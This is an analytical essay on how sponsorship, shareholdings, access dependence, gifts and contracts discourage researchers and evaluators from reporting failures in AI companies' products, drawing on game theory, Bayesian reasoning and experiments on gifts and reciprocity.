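# Social pressures that keep researchers from reporting failures in sponsors' products

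## Who witnesses AI failures and what ties them to the company

Many of the people best placed to see an artificial intelligence (AI) system fail receive a salary, a grant, free computing or just permission to keep using the system from the company that made it. Such a company is a sponsor, and a failure is any behaviour of its product that harms people, misleads them or breaks the limits the company has claimed for it. Medicine and auditing have a long literature on how sponsorship affects what people report, while the literature on AI is newer and smaller.

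Suppose a university group uses $1,000 of credit from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to test whether a chatbot gives safe advice about medicines. The group finds that one common way of phrasing a question gets the model to recommend a dangerous combination of drugs. The credit is almost gone, and the follow-up study needs more. According to OpenAI's *Researcher Access Program FAQ*, the company does not top up an old award, so the group has to file a new application, in which it can describe its progress, and wait for the next quarterly review. It must decide whether to publish before or after it applies.

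Nothing in the FAQ makes a second award depend on favourable results, and many departments could find $1,000 elsewhere. But the group cannot know how the company will react to its paper. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers the same amount through the programme described in *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* and reserves the right to reject an application for any reason without explanation. It receives thousands of applications a month, so any refusal could have an innocent explanation, but a group that publishes and then hears nothing cannot tell whether that is the real reason.

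### The witnesses and their ties

A witness is anyone who learns of a failure first-hand. Some are insiders, meaning current or former employees and contractors. Others are outside evaluators, who test a system without working for its maker.

| Witness | What the witness can usually see | What the witness may lose |
|---|---|---|
| Employee | Unreleased models, internal tests, launch decisions | Salary, shares, the goodwill of colleagues |
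| Contractor | The part of the product that the contract covers | The next contract |
| Grant holder | Released models, over months of study | Credits, a stipend, mentors, a possible job |
| Invited tester | Models shortly before release | Future invitations and early access |
| Paid evaluator | Models before release, sometimes with internal information | A client, and access that other work depends on |
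| Bounty hunter | Flaws in products, found in return for a reward | The reward and a place in the programme |

Ordinary users see failures too, and most have no obligation to the company. But DeVerna, Yan and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* that when a chatbot's guidance harms someone, no record exists outside the platform, the user has no channel for reporting it, and no independent researcher can measure the consequences.

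Employees know the most and have the most money at stake. They are often the only people with access to a company's internal practices, according to "A Right to Warn", an open letter by former staff of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic that Tech Policy Press' *Stopping AI Harm Starts with Protecting Whistleblowers* describes. *Anthropic's IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) calculates that when Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, its 5,300 employees held shares and options worth an estimated $232 billion, or about $44 million each. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports an estimate that up to 2,800 employees held more than $10 million, which would put the typical holding much closer to $10 million than to the average. Staff other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first day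 and another 35% after the company's 2026 earnings, so more than half of it stayed tied to the share price for longer.

An employee with $10 million in shares loses $500,000 if the price falls 5%, and colleagues may lose similar amounts, which is a reason to keep quiet about a failure. The wealth could also make it easier to speak up, since an employee who has sold a tenth of such a holding can afford to lose the job. These figures measure only the size of the stake, so they don't show how it affected anyone's behavior.

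An outside evaluator who holds no shares in a company may still need its continued goodwill, a condition known as access dependence. OpenAI's *Early Access Terms* (2024), which covered safety researchers who wanted to study unreleased models, allowed the company to stop access without notice. OpenAI's *Red Teaming Network*, a 2023 call for experts to attack its models and find weaknesses, offered payment for each project but let OpenAI choose who worked on each one. Some members might work as little as five hours a year. CyberScoop reported in 2026 that OpenAI still vets the members and steers the work at its own discretion. OpenAI's *Early access for safety testing* lists these programmes alongside specialist testing organisations and government institutes, which have their own working arrangements.

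Even a researcher who pays full price needs an account, which the company can suspend. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) reported in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that companies had suspended accounts during good-faith research, and that a suspension also harms the researcher's other projects, which rely on the same access. HackerOne, a company that runs reporting programmes for security flaws, now offers a standard safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith testing, but it applies only to the systems of organisations that adopt it (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

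The larger gifts also bring researchers into contact with company staff. Anthropic gives the fellows in its AI safety programme about $15,000 a month for computing and close mentorship from its researchers, and over 35% of past fellows went on to join the company full-time. Help Net Security's *OpenAI opens applications for an external AI safety research fellowship* describes a similar combination of a stipend, computing and staff mentors. A mentor can become a co-author, a friend and a referee for the next job. The 35% figure makes the hope of a job realistic, but it isn't evidence that fellows softened anything, and a safety researcher may do a great deal of good inside the company. Gifts made on a much larger scale probably create little personal obligation, because nobody at the company knows the recipient. R&D World's *OpenAI debuts ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* describes one such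 gift, free access for up to 100,000 people.

Reputation can also tie people to a company. Grant recipients under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity Grant Program Terms* agree to let the company use their names and project titles in its promotional material.

Outside researchers often need friends at the company to do their work, so those with the best access often have the most relationships to damage. Longpre and colleagues described a strong impression among researchers that knowing OpenAI employees improved one's chances of getting into its programmes. Anthropic does not exempt its grant holders from its usage policy, even for research that tries to provoke forbidden outputs, but a close collaborator of an employee can ask that employee to seek an exemption. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, found that they had to approach personal contacts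 to draw attention to their jailbreaks, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards.

Researchers may also be influenced by companies that have not yet sponsored them. In *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the proceedings of a National Academies workshop, the Duke University cardiology researcher Adrian Hernandez recalled coordinating a very large drug trial with fairly neutral results. The sponsor lost interest. A colleague told Hernandez to keep the data because it could make his career, and he realized he might start choosing questions to suit whichever company came next. He thought a future sponsor's influence was much harder to track than a current sponsor's.

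A declaration of interests, in which authors list their money, shares and relationships, will rarely mention a job that the author hopes for. The dataset in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) would also miss such a tie, because it draws on authors' affiliations and the funding they acknowledge. Authors leave out more obvious ties too. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues counted more than a thousand people whom Meta's research blog names as recipients of funding or fellowships, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta or Facebook. The gap is only suggestive, because people and papers are different units. Bak-Coleman and colleagues guess that researchers regard the ties as irrelevant to their work, and do not suspect concealment.

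### Four causes of silence

Readers can't tell from a finding's absence why it was never published, so it is easy to blame every missing finding on the company or on the researcher.

Suppression occurs when a sponsor acts to block, delay or alter a finding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that X, the social media company, sent some researchers notices telling them to delete all the data they held or pay $42,000 a month. They also report that four Meta employees alleged the company deleted evidence of harm to children. Meta replied that any such deletions protected the privacy of minors. Outsiders may dispute the motive in such cases, but they at least have a letter or an edit as evidence.

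Researchers who self-censor withhold or soften a finding without being told to, so no letter documents it. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who shared results only with close personal contacts, and an incentive to study less dangerous attacks because nobody knew how companies or peers would react to research on more dangerous ones. Bak-Coleman and colleagues add that researchers who rely on a company's data feed may hesitate to publish work based on data they collected independently from its public pages. Neither group gives figures for how often this happens. Longpre and colleagues drew on informal conversations among themselves and their colleagues, and researchers who drop a finding have little reason to say so.

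A legal duty can silence a witness who is willing to speak. Barton-Cooper and Gleave document that Anthropic's bounty programme for weapons-related jailbreaks forbids participants to reveal flaws, "even resolved ones", without consent, and that OpenAI's rules cover all prompts, outputs and findings. For employees, according to the National Law Review, whistleblowers in 2024 revealed broad confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement agreements, which are promises not to criticise the company publicly, even if the criticism is true. In *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows*, Ronick supports a proposed law that would override both kinds of agreement. Legal duty differs from suppression mostly in timing, because the witness makes the promise before there is anything to hide. If the company later invokes the contract to stop a particular paper, both are present.

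That leaves honest doubt, which may be about the finding itself or about the harm of publicizing it. Longpre and colleagues point out that someone testing a closed system often cannot tell whether the model declined a request or a separate filter caught it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want far more disclosure than companies now allow, but even they hold that nobody should publicly post a powerful jailbreak before the developer has fixed it, because criminals and terrorists could use it.

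Honest doubt is a good reason for a witness to stay silent, but it should not last indefinitely. A replication should settle the doubt about the finding, and a fix should remove most of the danger in describing it. If the witness still says nothing after that, one of the other causes is the more likely explanation. But a witness with a grant at stake has an incentive to find the doubts persuasive, and may not know which cause is keeping them silent.

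### Whom the witness tells

The company is usually the right place to report a failure first, because only it can fix its model. In Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Karl Koch, who campaigns for better protection of AI whistleblowers, argues that good internal channels catch risks early and stop small issues from growing into crises. But a report can also go no further than the company. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper wrote to the safety address of Elon Musk's xAI, now SpaceXAI, with screenshots of egregiously harmful outputs, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

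Barton-Cooper went on to write about it. Another witness could reasonably have stopped there, feeling they had done their duty because the people responsible had the evidence and it was up to them to act. But users, customers and officials would then have known no more than before, so disclosure, in the sense of making a failure known outside the company, would not have begun.

A regulator can take information that a witness could not safely publish. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) concluded that companies could give government sensitive commercial information at little risk, provided officials kept it secure. In comments on a draft, LawAI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) proposed a dedicated hotline, partly to protect trade secrets and partly to assure witnesses that somebody would use their information. Ganz and Koch's *SB 53 protects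 whistleblowers in AI* explains that California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems, protects employees who report inside the company, to the state's Attorney General or to a federal authority. The law does not include journalists among those recipients. Officials may also keep what they receive private. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) distinguishes the safety frameworks that developers must publish under such laws from the reports they make privately to regulators.

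Only publication lets patients stop relying on bad advice and lets other researchers check the result and look for the same flaw in rival products. Ties to the company also discourage publication the most, whereas a private report carries little risk for the witness and may even earn some thanks. The usual compromise in computer security is coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the maker first and publishes after a fix or an agreed time. The university group could likewise send OpenAI the drug result, agree on a date, and publish then, regardless of what has happened to its application for credits.

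### How companies manage information about risk

The most systematic account of the company's side dates from 2025. Ezell and Bucknall, in *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development*, looked at the history of tobacco, pharmaceuticals and chemicals and derived four kinds of practice that can keep outsiders from learning about risks:

- *Information generation*: influencing which research gets done, and how.
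- *Information visibility*: controlling who sees the results, inside the company and outside it.
- *Perceived credibility*: shaping how far people trust the evidence and how they interpret it.
- *Acknowledgment*: avoiding or limiting any recognition that a risk exists.

The categories come from older industries, so they are a guide to what AI companies could do and have an incentive to do, but they don't establish that every company does it.

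Confidentiality agreements and rules on approval before publication limit the visibility of findings, so they most directly affect witnesses, who already know something. Control over the generation of findings acts earlier and determines whether there will be a witness at all. In a collaboration between Meta and academics that Bak-Coleman and colleagues discuss, every experimental design needed Meta's approval, and researchers cannot witness a failure in an experiment that is never run. A company can also fund only those researchers whose methods and interests already suit it. The published record then favours the company even though every one of them reports honestly, so a favourable literature does not by itself prove that anyone stayed silent.

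After reporting a failure, a witness still has to be believed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that developers grade the severity of jailbreaks themselves, often against unpublished criteria, and have a reputational interest in rating it low. At the National Academies workshop, the epidemiologist David Michaels described an extreme version of this problem, quoting the line "doubt is our product" from a tobacco industry memo. Manufactured doubt can also create honest doubt, since a careful researcher who reads that the evidence is disputed may well wait for more.

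Acknowledging failures mainly concerns the company's own conduct, though reluctance to do so may explain some unanswered emails. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that if a developer documents a risk, the record could later help plaintiffs prove negligence.

All four categories describe things that companies do, so they don't cover a researcher who drops a finding out of gratitude to a company that never asked for anything. Ezell and Bucknall review seven groups of remedies, including protection for people who report risks. LawAI argues for such protection on the ground that fear of retaliation discourages employees from coming forward. It would do little for a researcher who stays silent out of gratitude rather than fear.

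## Theory: why witnesses stay silent and what their silence hides

Gratitude and fear both discourage witnesses from speaking, but a witness who feels little of either may still keep quiet, because one person bears the loss from speaking while many share the benefit. Suppose that by publishing, the university group that found a chatbot recommending a dangerous combination of drugs would spare 100,000 patients an average of $100 of harm each, but lose its next $1,000 of credit. Patients as a whole would gain $10 million. A researcher who was one of those patients, and who cared only about their own gains and losses, would gain $100 and lose $1,000, and so would say nothing.

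Most researchers care about the other patients, and many would like the publication. Suppose these motives make disclosure worth $2,000 to the researcher. A researcher who was the only witness would then report the failure. If others have seen it too, though, the researcher can wait for one of them to report it.

### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) models this situation as a game with n witnesses. Each gains a benefit b if the failure becomes public, no matter who reports it, and each one who reports it suffers a harm c, which is smaller than b. They decide at the same time, without talking to each other. The harm can include lost income, retaliation or the discomfort of seeming ungrateful, a discomfort psychologists have studied in laboratory experiments on gifts.

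A witness's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. Staying silent avoids c and is better if somebody else will speak, but speaking is better if nobody else will, since b − c is positive.

To find out what identical witnesses would do, suppose that each stays silent with probability q. A witness who speaks gets b − c for certain. A witness who stays silent gets b unless all the n − 1 others stay silent too, which happens with probability q^(n−1), so silence is worth b(1 − q^(n−1)) on average. If one option were worth more, everybody would choose it, and then it would stop being the better option. The game therefore settles where the two are equal:

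b − c = b(1 − q^(n−1)), which gives q = (c/b)^(1/(n−1)).

The chance that all n witnesses stay silent is q^n, or (c/b)^(n/(n−1)). The researcher above has a cost of $1,000 and a benefit of $2,000, so c/b is 0.5.

| Witnesses | Each stays silent (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody speaks (c/b = 0.5) | Nobody speaks (c/b = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 25% | 1% |
| 5 | 84% | 42% | 6% |
| 10 | 93% | 46% | 8% |
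| 100 | 99% | 50% | 10% |

Adding witnesses makes total silence more likely, because each newcomer makes the others more reluctant to speak, and this outweighs the chance that the newcomer will speak. Real witnesses don't decide at random, but the 93% could equally describe a population in which 93 people out of 100 would keep quiet in this position. Witnesses gain nothing on average by leaving the job to each other, since each ends up with b − c, the same as if they had spoken every time.

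In the last column, the chance that all ten witnesses stay silent drops from 46% to 8% when the cost falls from half of the benefit to a tenth. A larger benefit has the same effect, so *Cooperation as a volunteer's dilemma and the strategy of conflict* (2009) concludes that increasing the damage from inaction makes it more likely that somebody acts. By that logic, somebody should be more likely to report a lethal flaw than an embarrassing one. But a company also has more to lose from the lethal flaw and may punish the witness more severely, so c could rise along with b.

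The game also has solutions in which one particular witness speaks and the rest stay silent, so the failure is reported without duplicated effort. Diekmann (1993) noted that people usually cannot reach these solutions without coordination. Ten employees who can discuss a failure could choose one person to report it and agree to share the legal bills. If confidentiality rules stop them from discussing it across teams, each must again guess whether someone else will report it.

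### Where real witnesses differ

The assumption that witnesses are identical is the easiest to attack. In *Let Me, or Let George?*, Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017) put people in groups where everyone but one member received a $10 bonus. Anyone else could offer to give up $1 (or $4 in some sessions) to help that member, and only the first volunteer paid. Between 15% and 36% of participants volunteered at the first possible instant, depending on the cost and on whether the others would learn who had paid. Bergstrom and colleagues concluded that these people wanted to be the one who helped, even if somebody else would have done it.

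Even a few eager witnesses make total silence much less likely. If 15% of witnesses are eager, a random group of ten has about a 20% chance of containing none of them, so the chance of total silence is at most about 20%, compared with 46% in the basic model. But giving up $4 is very different from risking a career. When the experimenters named the donors publicly, raising the cost from $1 to $4 cut the eager share from 36% to 19% and raised the share who would not help even if no one else could from 17% to 42%. If only 2% of witnesses were eager to report a failure even if it meant losing their job, a group of ten would include none of them about 82% of the time.

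Laboratory results also contradict the prediction that larger groups are more likely to have no volunteers. Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017), in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer’s Dilemma*, found that individuals volunteered less in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but that cases in which nobody volunteered became rarer. They could explain this by assuming some randomness in people's choices. So the claim that each witness feels less responsible in a crowd is safer than the claim that a crowd of witnesses is more likely to stay silent.

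In Diekmann's model, the cost of speaking is also the same however many people speak, whereas a company that could easily dismiss one critic might hesitate to dismiss six. Amir, Machowska and Tian (2025), in *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies*, let the cost fall exponentially with the number of volunteers and found that larger groups can then be more likely to succeed if the initial cost is low enough. In the example with ten witnesses and a c/b of 0.5, if every additional speaker halves the cost to each, the chance of total silence falls from 46% to about 23%, which is a reason for witnesses to write joint letters.

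Witnesses can often watch each other. Weesie (1994), in *Incomplete Information and Timing in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, studied versions of the dilemma in which each player decides how long to wait in the hope that another will act first. Even if a failure eventually comes out, it can harm users while the witnesses wait.

The model also assumes that one report is enough. If people disbelieve a lone accuser, a witness has a reason to wait until others are ready to speak. *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) analyses this problem for victims of abuse. When the punishment for a convicted abuser is large relative to what the abuser gains, victims become more willing to report if they expect others to report too. A judge can then learn almost nothing from their reports, because a victim may be reporting mainly in the expectation that others will. One remedy the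 paper considers is a smaller punishment, which suggests that heavy fines may not be a good way to bring AI failures to light.

Acting on a report can also expose the person who made it. According to *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, an authority that intervenes whenever a monitor reports gives the accused a signal of what the monitor said, which the accused can use to target threats. Authorities that respond too readily can therefore discourage the reports they depend on. A regulator that inspects an AI company the day after an employee calls may get fewer calls than one that also inspects at random.

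### When the witness wants the next contract

The volunteer's dilemma models a single decision, but many outside evaluators hope to be hired again. Suppose an evaluator makes a profit of $100,000 a year from one AI company and values money 10% less for each year it is delayed. All its future contracts with that company are then worth $900,000 today. If publishing a failure would raise the chance of losing the client by 20 percentage points, the expected cost of publishing is $180,000, even if the company never threatens anybody. A researcher who depends on access can do the same calculation, counting future papers instead of profits.

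Staying silent can also lose the evaluator business if the failure comes out later and people learn that the evaluator knew. Suppose the evaluator has five such clients and would lose them all, because a favourable report from a discredited evaluator is worthless to the company that paid for it. The loss would be $4.5 million, and publishing would be the better choice if the chance of exposure were above 4%. For an evaluator with only one client, the chance would have to be above 20%.

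Whether evaluators report what they find depends a lot on whether anyone can check. Elamin's *Believe Only What You See* models credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay, as players in an endlessly repeated game. If nobody can ever verify a rating, there is no equilibrium in which the agency reveals what it knows. If investors have even a small chance of verifying ratings, a sufficiently patient agency reveals everything. A publicly released AI model resembles the verifiable case, because other researchers can repeat the test. A version that only the evaluator saw, and that the company altered before launch, is closer to the unverifiable case.

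Auditors have faced this conflict for much longer. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* points out that the organizations auditors examine also hire them, pay them and can fire them. *Does Size Matter?* (2000) sets out a 1981 argument by DeAngelo that auditors therefore have an incentive to report favourably to keep clients. But the same paper found that, among companies that might be in financial trouble, an audit office's larger clients were more likely to receive a going-concern report, which warns that the company may not survive. The incentive to keep clients would suggest the opposite. Perhaps auditors are more careful with clients whose collapse would make the news. That would fit the calculation above, because a larger client means a larger fee at risk but also more damage from exposure.

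Auditors may also be biased without making any such calculation. *Contingent economic rents* describes an experiment with 73 audit partners from four of the largest firms. The researchers varied whether the client also bought other services and whether the firm had bid low to win the client, hoping to earn the money back in later years. The prospect of future income strengthened the partners' wish to keep the client, and they began to interpret the evidence in the client's favour before they had reached a decision. An AI evaluator in the same position might sincerely believe that a worrying result needed one more test.

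A change in who paid for bond ratings provides something close to a natural experiment. Standard & Poor's (S&P) switched from charging investors to charging bond issuers in 1974, four years after its rival Moody's. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower while only Moody's charged issuers. After S&P switched, its ratings rose until they no longer differed from Moody's. They rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, which were those expected to bring S&P higher fees or those with lower credit quality.

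*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) found that rating agencies became relatively more accurate and timely predictors of default after they began to charge issuers, and it interprets the rise in ratings as a sign of better information. Issuers may tell an agency things that they would not tell the public. AI companies could similarly argue that a close relationship with evaluators, though it discourages them from publishing failures, may also let them find those failures in the first place.

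Charging investors instead of issuers doesn't remove the problem either. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports evidence that raters can favor what a paying investor wants to hear, though less so when the rated company has sophisticated investors who scrutinize the rating. In *Rating the raters*, Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet (2009) found that concern for reputation is enough to discipline the agencies only under limited conditions. They advocated a "platform-pays" model, which would end direct payment from issuer to agency. A trial with environmental auditors in India has tested a similar separation.

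### How honest researchers can produce a biased literature

The silent witnesses discussed so far all knew about a failure. In *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, Holman and Bruner (2017) studied what happens when a sponsor instead funds only researchers whose methods already suit it. They called this industrial selection and used drugs for irregular heartbeats as an example.

In the late 1970s cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard wanted to know whether patients lived longer, which took years to establish. Joel Morganroth and Roger Winkle measured whether the drugs suppressed the irregular beats, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded researchers who used the quicker measure, and they arranged for Morganroth to chair a conference on how regulators should evaluate the drugs. When Winkle found signs of deadly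 side effects and began more rigorous studies, the companies cancelled his contracts.

Morganroth's views were the same before and after he took industry money. But funding allowed researchers like him to publish a lot, and researchers who publish a lot write the textbooks and sit on advisory panels. The quicker measure became the default even for scientists without industry funding. A large trial then showed that the drugs increased the risk of death. By then, the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, by the lower estimates. Several industry-funded researchers had leading roles in that trial, which makes it hard to argue that they were corrupt.

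To rule out unconscious bias, Holman and Bruner simulated 20 scientists who learn rationally from their own results and those of their colleagues. Each must choose between giving a drug, which succeeds 45% of the time, and withholding it, which succeeds 50% of the time. Their methods differ, so some scientists get results that favor the drug, and a sponsor pays for extra trials by those scientists. When a scientist retires, the replacement is more likely to learn the methods of a productive researcher. Even modest funding made the group significantly less likely to settle on the right answer, and more funding made it less likely still. If all the scientists started with the same method, the sponsor had nobody to select and the effect disappeared.

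A sponsor can reduce the share of papers that report a failure even when all researchers publish everything they find. Suppose ten groups study a chatbot's medical advice. Five hold long conversations with it, as a worried patient might, and find a dangerous failure. The other five test it with exam questions and don't find it. If each group publishes two papers a year, 10 of the 20 papers report the failure. If the company then gives the exam groups enough computing to publish eight papers a year each, only 10 of 50 papers report it, and the share falls from 50% to 20%.

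More public money doesn't necessarily help. Holman and Bruner added a public agency to their model and had it fund the most productive researchers. This made things worse, because the sponsor's favourites now looked the most productive. The agency improved matters if it ignored work that industry had paid for. To do that, it has to know which work industry paid for, and researchers often leave such ties out of their declarations of interests.

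Fernández Pinto and Fernández Pinto (2023), in *Epistemic diversity and industrial selection bias*, objected that the sponsor in Holman and Bruner's model knows in advance how each scientist's research will tend to turn out, which no real company does. They simulated 100 scientists and a sponsor that starts out ignorant and learns from the results of those it funds. They expected this to weaken the sponsor's influence, but the sponsor could still disrupt the consensus, and with very diverse methods it could push the scientists to the wrong conclusion. A second funder that chose at random made this harder. Scientists in both simulations keep the same method throughout their careers, but real researchers can change theirs, so the models probably exaggerate how long a bad consensus would last.

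In research on technology, a company can select researchers through access as well as money. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe a collaboration with Meta on the 2020 US election in which two academics with existing ties to the company got the leading roles. The two could choose their team only from people who had taken part in an earlier Meta data project. The collaboration's independent observer called it "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues expect researchers chosen this way to gain prestige and go on to referee other people's papers, as the cardiologists did. They give examples but don't measure how far the literature has shifted.

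### What silence tells a reader

The fewer failures witnesses report, the less a customer should be reassured by hearing of none. Suppose experience with similar products suggests a 30% chance that this one has a serious failure, and that witnesses never report a failure that isn't there. Out of 1,000 such products, 300 have the failure. If witnesses report 90% of the failures, 730 products have no report, and 30 of those are faulty, or about 4%. If witnesses report only half, 850 products have no report, and 150 of those are faulty, or about 18%.

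This is an application of Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. With a prior probability p of failure and a probability r that witnesses report a failure if there is one, the probability of failure after silence is

p(1 − r) / (p(1 − r) + 1 − p).

If r is zero, silence is uninformative and the customer should still put the probability of failure at 30%. The volunteer's dilemma gives one possible value of r. With c/b at 0.5, two witnesses leave a failure unreported 25% of the time, so their silence should lower the customer's estimate to about 10%. Ten witnesses leave it unreported 46% of the time, so their silence should lower the estimate only to about 17%. The laboratory results on group size are a reason not to rely on that comparison, but they don't justify the common assumption that somebody would surely have reported a failure.

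The value of r, the share of failures that get reported, also depends on whether anyone looked for them. If the usual tests would catch 60% of failures and witnesses report 90% of those, r is 54%, and silence again leaves about a 17% chance of a failure. Industrial selection affects the share that tests catch, so it can mislead a reader even when every witness is candid.

Allowing for false reports mostly weakens the evidence a report provides. If witnesses report half of the real failures and wrongly accuse 10% of sound products, the chance of failure when they stay silent is 19%, almost the same as without false reports. But the chance of failure after a report drops from 100% to 68%, so a company has some grounds to ask for time to check the report.

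A company with a sound product is worse off when its witnesses cannot speak freely. Customers will put the risk at 4% if they know that witnesses report 90% of failures, but at 18% if they suspect that witnesses report half, and they cannot tell from the product itself which estimate is right. The company could persuade them that failures get reported by publishing the contracts its evaluators sign, provided those contracts let the evaluators publish their findings.

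Readers can also go wrong by treating each evaluator's silence as separate evidence. If the probability of a failure is initially 30%, and ten evaluators would each independently report one half of the time, silence from all ten lowers that probability to less than 0.1%. But if all ten have the same contract with the same company, and would either all report the failure or all stay silent, their silence provides no more evidence than one evaluator's, and the probability is still about 18%.

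## Experiments on gifts, loyalty and bad news

In the volunteer's dilemma, the discomfort of seeming ungrateful is one reason for a researcher to stay silent. Nobody can observe that discomfort directly, but an experimenter can remove every other reason to favour a sponsor and measure the favouritism that remains.

### Small gifts at someone else's expense

*You Owe Me* (Malmendier and Schmidt, 2017) reports an experiment with students in Munich. One student, the buyer, chose between two producers' products on behalf of another, the client. Each product was a lottery that paid the client one of two amounts with equal probability. The buyer earned 20 tokens whatever they chose, while the producer who made the sale earned 16 and the other producer nothing. Before learning what the products were worth, one producer could either keep an extra token or give it to the buyer, who would then receive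 two. The producers never found out which product the buyer picked, and everybody got new partners in the next round, so the buyer could expect nothing in return for favouring the giver.

A 2012 draft of the paper covered 356 students. The table shows how often buyers in that draft chose the product of the producer who could give a gift.

| Value to the client, compared with the rival product | No gifts possible | Gift given | Gift withheld |
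|---|---|---|---|
| 2 tokens higher | 92% | 93% | 56% |
| The same | 42% | 85% | 26% |
| 2 tokens lower | Under 10% | 47% | Almost never |
| 6 tokens lower | Under 10% | 49% | Almost never |
| All rounds | 34% | 68% | 21% |

*You owe me* (American Economic Association, 2017) reports an experiment, with 740 students in its final version, in which buyers chose products for a client. When sellers could not give gifts, buyers nearly always chose the better product. After receiving a gift worth a tenth of their wage, almost half chose one that was plainly worse for the client. Malmendier and Schmidt estimate that a gift raised a seller's chance of a sale by 29 percentage points and that withholding one lowered it by 15.

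In the draft, nearly all the buyers agreed that the producer wanted to influence them, and 62.5% admitted that it had strongly affected their decisions. They guessed that they had made the choice their client would have made 64.0% of the time, and the true figure was 63.9%. Their guess for the other buyers was 57.9%.

Buyers were also much more careful with their own money. When Malmendier and Schmidt removed the client and let the buyers keep the proceeds, fewer than 5% chose a giver's product that was worth six tokens less. A researcher testing a chatbot is more like a buyer with a client, because the harm from a dangerous chatbot falls mostly on its users and seldom on the researcher. But the final version of the experiment added rounds in which the giver's product was worth 16 tokens less to the client than its rival, and the regressions imply that buyers seldom chose it even after a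 gift.

The right-hand column of the table suggests that disappointment, like gratitude, can bias people. AI companies can't fund every applicant, and a researcher they turned down might judge their products too harshly.

In Munich, tripling the gift reduced how often buyers chose the giver's product, from 68% of rounds to 50%. Malmendier and Schmidt think buyers felt less obliged by the larger gift because they expected to be given something that would benefit them so much. The difference was only marginally significant in the paper's final version, so the result is weaker evidence that large gifts are harmless than that small ones are not. Yet many rules restrict only larger gifts. More than half of US states let legislators accept gifts below a threshold, which ranges from $10 a year in Arizona to $500 in Texas.

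Sponsorship can also shift judgments that have no right answer. Ann Harvey and colleagues reported in 2010 that people rating paintings preferred those shown beside the logo of the company sponsoring the experiment. Even an offer of sponsorship had this effect. A 2011 follow-up found no such shift among art experts, which is somewhat reassuring if AI researchers are as expert in their own field.

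Chao (2015) found that people repaid the mere intention to give, whatever the giver's motive. A favour need not involve money. In *Immaterial and monetary gifts in economic transactions*, Kirchler and Palan (2017) complimented people selling ice cream and kebabs, who then gave them larger portions. A mentor's praise could therefore create an obligation that would not appear in a declaration of interests.

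Experienced professionals also respond to gifts. For *Hidden Persuaders*, Maréchal and Thöni (2018) had five sales representatives visit 220 Swiss drugstores and pharmacies, whose staff did not know they were part of an experiment. On 109 randomly selected visits, the representative began by handing over six tubes of toothpaste worth less than $10 in total. Those visits brought in more than twice as much revenue on average as the others. The effect was especially strong when the representative dealt with the store's manager, who usually owned the shop, so people sometimes repay a gift with their own money.

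If the buyer and the representative had never met, however, the gift tended to reduce sales. Gifts may therefore work best within an existing relationship, but Maréchal and Thöni found this by exploring the data afterwards, so it needs replication. Shared experience alone may not create such a relationship. In the experiment in *The Impact of Gifts and Shared Experiences on an Investor-Manager Relationship* (Hoyer and van Winden, 2025), investors decided whether to keep a manager who had picked a project for them at random. A small transfer, which cost the manager 10 units and gave the investor 20, strongly affected the decision even though it revealed nothing about the project. Having watched an earlier, unrelated project succeed or fail with the same manager had no detectable effect.

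Some experiments have found no sign of reciprocity. *Gratitude, indebtedness, and reciprocity* (2020) tried to repeat a 2006 study in which people who had received help went on to help others more. This time receiving help made no difference, and people who felt more grateful or indebted did not help more either. The Munich result rests on many more decisions, but the failed replication is a reason not to assume that its 29 percentage points would hold everywhere.

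### Industry meals and doctors' prescriptions

Doctors' responses to gifts from drug companies might be a better guide to AI researchers' behavior than experiments with students and tokens, because doctors have long careers and real patients. DeJong and colleagues (2016) matched drug companies' payments to prescriptions under Medicare, the US public insurance for older people, for about 280,000 doctors and four brand-name drugs. About 95% of the payments were meals, and these cost less than $20 on average. Doctors who had accepted a single meal connected with a drug were more likely to prescribe it over its competitors. The odds were 18% higher for rosuvastatin, which lowers cholesterol, and more than twice as high for the antidepressant desvenlafaxine.

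A later study of 667,278 doctors, *Association between industry payments and prescribing costly medications*, linked payments of any size to the prescribing of expensive drugs with no apparent extra benefit. With so many doctors, coincidence is very unlikely, but the study can't establish that the payments caused the prescriptions. Sales representatives choose whom to take to lunch, and they have good reason to favor doctors who already like the drug. *Influence of pharmaceutical marketing on Medicare prescriptions in the District of Columbia* acknowledges this possibility but describes an effect of the gifts as more likely.

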